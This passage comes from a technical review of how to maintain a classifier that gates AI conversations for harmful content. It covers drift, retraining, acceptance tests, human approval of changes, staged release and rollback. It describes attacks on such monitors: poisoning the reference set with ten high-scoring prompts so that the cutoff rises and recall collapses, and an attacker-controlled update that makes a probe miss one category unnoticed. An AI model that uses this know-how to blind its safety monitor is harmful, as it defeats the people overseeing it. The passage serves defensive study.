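"Repaired" means that an update passed the test, but an update could pass without helping. Recall was higher than with the old probes in 44 of the 79 repairs, the same in 27 and lower in eight. The median change was 1.4 points, but each recall measurement had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so the test could pass a bad update or reject a good one. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier in only one episode, and they later found that refitted probes on the original classifier also passed with a larger test set.

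The 5-point tolerance for false positives is far too loose for the worked example, where a rise from 0.5% to 5.5% would mean 54,890 false flags a day. The largest increase from any accepted update was 0.89 points, but even that would nearly triple the example's false flags.

Using live traffic would also require more labels. In the episode with the fine-tuned classifier, 47 of the 300 test items were harmful. At a prevalence of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 23,500 random conversations to find that many, although sampling by score would reduce the number.

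Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge several other limits. They tested the full procedure on only one classifier and one dataset of single-turn English conversations. They added the attacks themselves, one category at a time, and a language model supplied the labels. Like their monitor, the method needs access to the gate's internals.

### Retraining on likely mistakes

DriftGuard, the system with five monitors, retrains the classifier after an alarm. Xin and colleagues updated the classifier with 800 recent labelled comments, chosen mainly to correct its mistakes. They aimed for 280 toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 200 more that concerned identity groups, 200 harmless ones that it was likely to flag, and 120 that it was unsure about. They compared this update with no update and with an update on 800 random comments, half of them toxic.

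| | No update | Random comments | Targeted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, recall | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| Civil Comments, accuracy | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DynaHate, recall | 0.711 | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| DynaHate, accuracy | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.601 |

The gain on DynaHate looks much larger, but random comments produced three quarters of it. Xin and colleagues chose a new cutoff after each update to reach a recall of at least 0.85, and the targeted update ended at 0.852. They didn't test the old classifier with a new cutoff, so much of the improvement could have come from the cutoff. The reported figures also imply that the false-positive rate on DynaHate rose from about 63% to 71%, which would make the classifier useless as a gate.

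The smaller gain on Civil Comments is better evidence for targeted updates, because the implied false-positive rate stayed at about 21%. However, the comparison with random comments is inconsistent. Xin and colleagues report higher recall for targeted updates on both datasets, but fewer missed toxic comments for random updates. On a single test set, the method with higher recall must miss fewer toxic comments, so either the test sets had different shares of toxic comments or some of the figures are wrong.

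### Automatic or human-approved changes

Automatic changes avoid the wait for approval, but that wait is often a small part of the total delay. If recall falls to 60% in the worked example, the gate misses an extra 600 harmful conversations a day, or 25 an hour. A four-hour wait for approval therefore adds about 100 misses, compared with 1,800 during the three days of labelling that confirmed the problem. Automation is more useful for obvious failures, such as a release that makes the gate flag everything.

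Automatic updates can also spread a fault faster than people can react. ilert's *Postmortem Library* describes an outage on November 18, 2025, at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and the system distributed a new copy every five minutes. Newer servers returned errors when the file exceeded their size limit. Older ones kept running but gave visitors a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked low scores turned away real people.

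Software that keeps learning from recent traffic can absorb a gradual or deliberate shift into its baseline, as happened in Sandoval and Topcu's simulations. Their acceptance test can drift too, because each accepted update sets the standard for the next. With a tolerance of 5 points each time, four updates could lower recall from 90% to 70% without failing a test. In the worked example, misses would triple to 600 a day. Weekly automatic retraining worked for Piet and colleagues while jailbreaks changed slowly, but it didn't prepare their detector for unfamiliar attacks.

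Software can reasonably restore coverage and return to a version that people have already approved, but a person should approve any new cutoff, training data or reference. Even lowering the cutoff, which lets the gate catch more harm, should not be automatic, because an attacker could exploit it to flood reviewers or block ordinary users.

### Safeguards for every change

The operator should keep the original snapshot as a reference that never updates automatically, and compare each new version with both that snapshot and the previous version. This would reveal the slide from 90% to 70%, provided the anchor labels still match the policy.

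The stored data also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference of 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, then set the cutoff to flag at most 1% of the set. The ten planted prompts accounted for all the flags allowed, which pushed the cutoff above every harmless prompt's score. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Few people should be able to edit the reference, and reviewers should read its highest-scoring items before anyone uses it to set a cutoff.

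Limits on cutoff movement should apply to the total change since the last approved snapshot. A weekly limit of 0.01 would let the cutoff rise from 0.80 to 0.99 in 19 weeks. Limits on error rates are better, because the same cutoff movement can have very different effects. For example, the operator could require a senior person's approval for any change that lowers anchor-set recall by more than 2 points.

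Before release, the new version should run in shadow mode on live traffic and pass a check on harmful items in each category, because overall metrics can hide a failure in one category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and tried to make a probe miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without changing overall ROC-AUC or the estimated false-positive rate enough to raise an alarm. A check with 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category caught all three, though Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attacks.

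The operator can then release the version in stages, first to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then everyone. At 1%, the gate in the worked example normally flags about 68 conversations a day. The new version from the snapshot example would flag about 168 if it kept the old cutoff, which is easy to notice within a day. A loss of recall would be much harder to see, because that 1% would contain only about 20 harmful conversations a day, and a fall in recall to 60% would raise daily misses only from two to eight. Staged release limits the damage from a bad version, but the operator still needs the anchor set and drills to measure recall.

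The old version should stay ready to run until the new one has passed these checks on full traffic. The operator should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, and should practise rolling back. After the release, the operator takes a new calibration snapshot, restarts the drift alarms against it, and records who approved the change and why.
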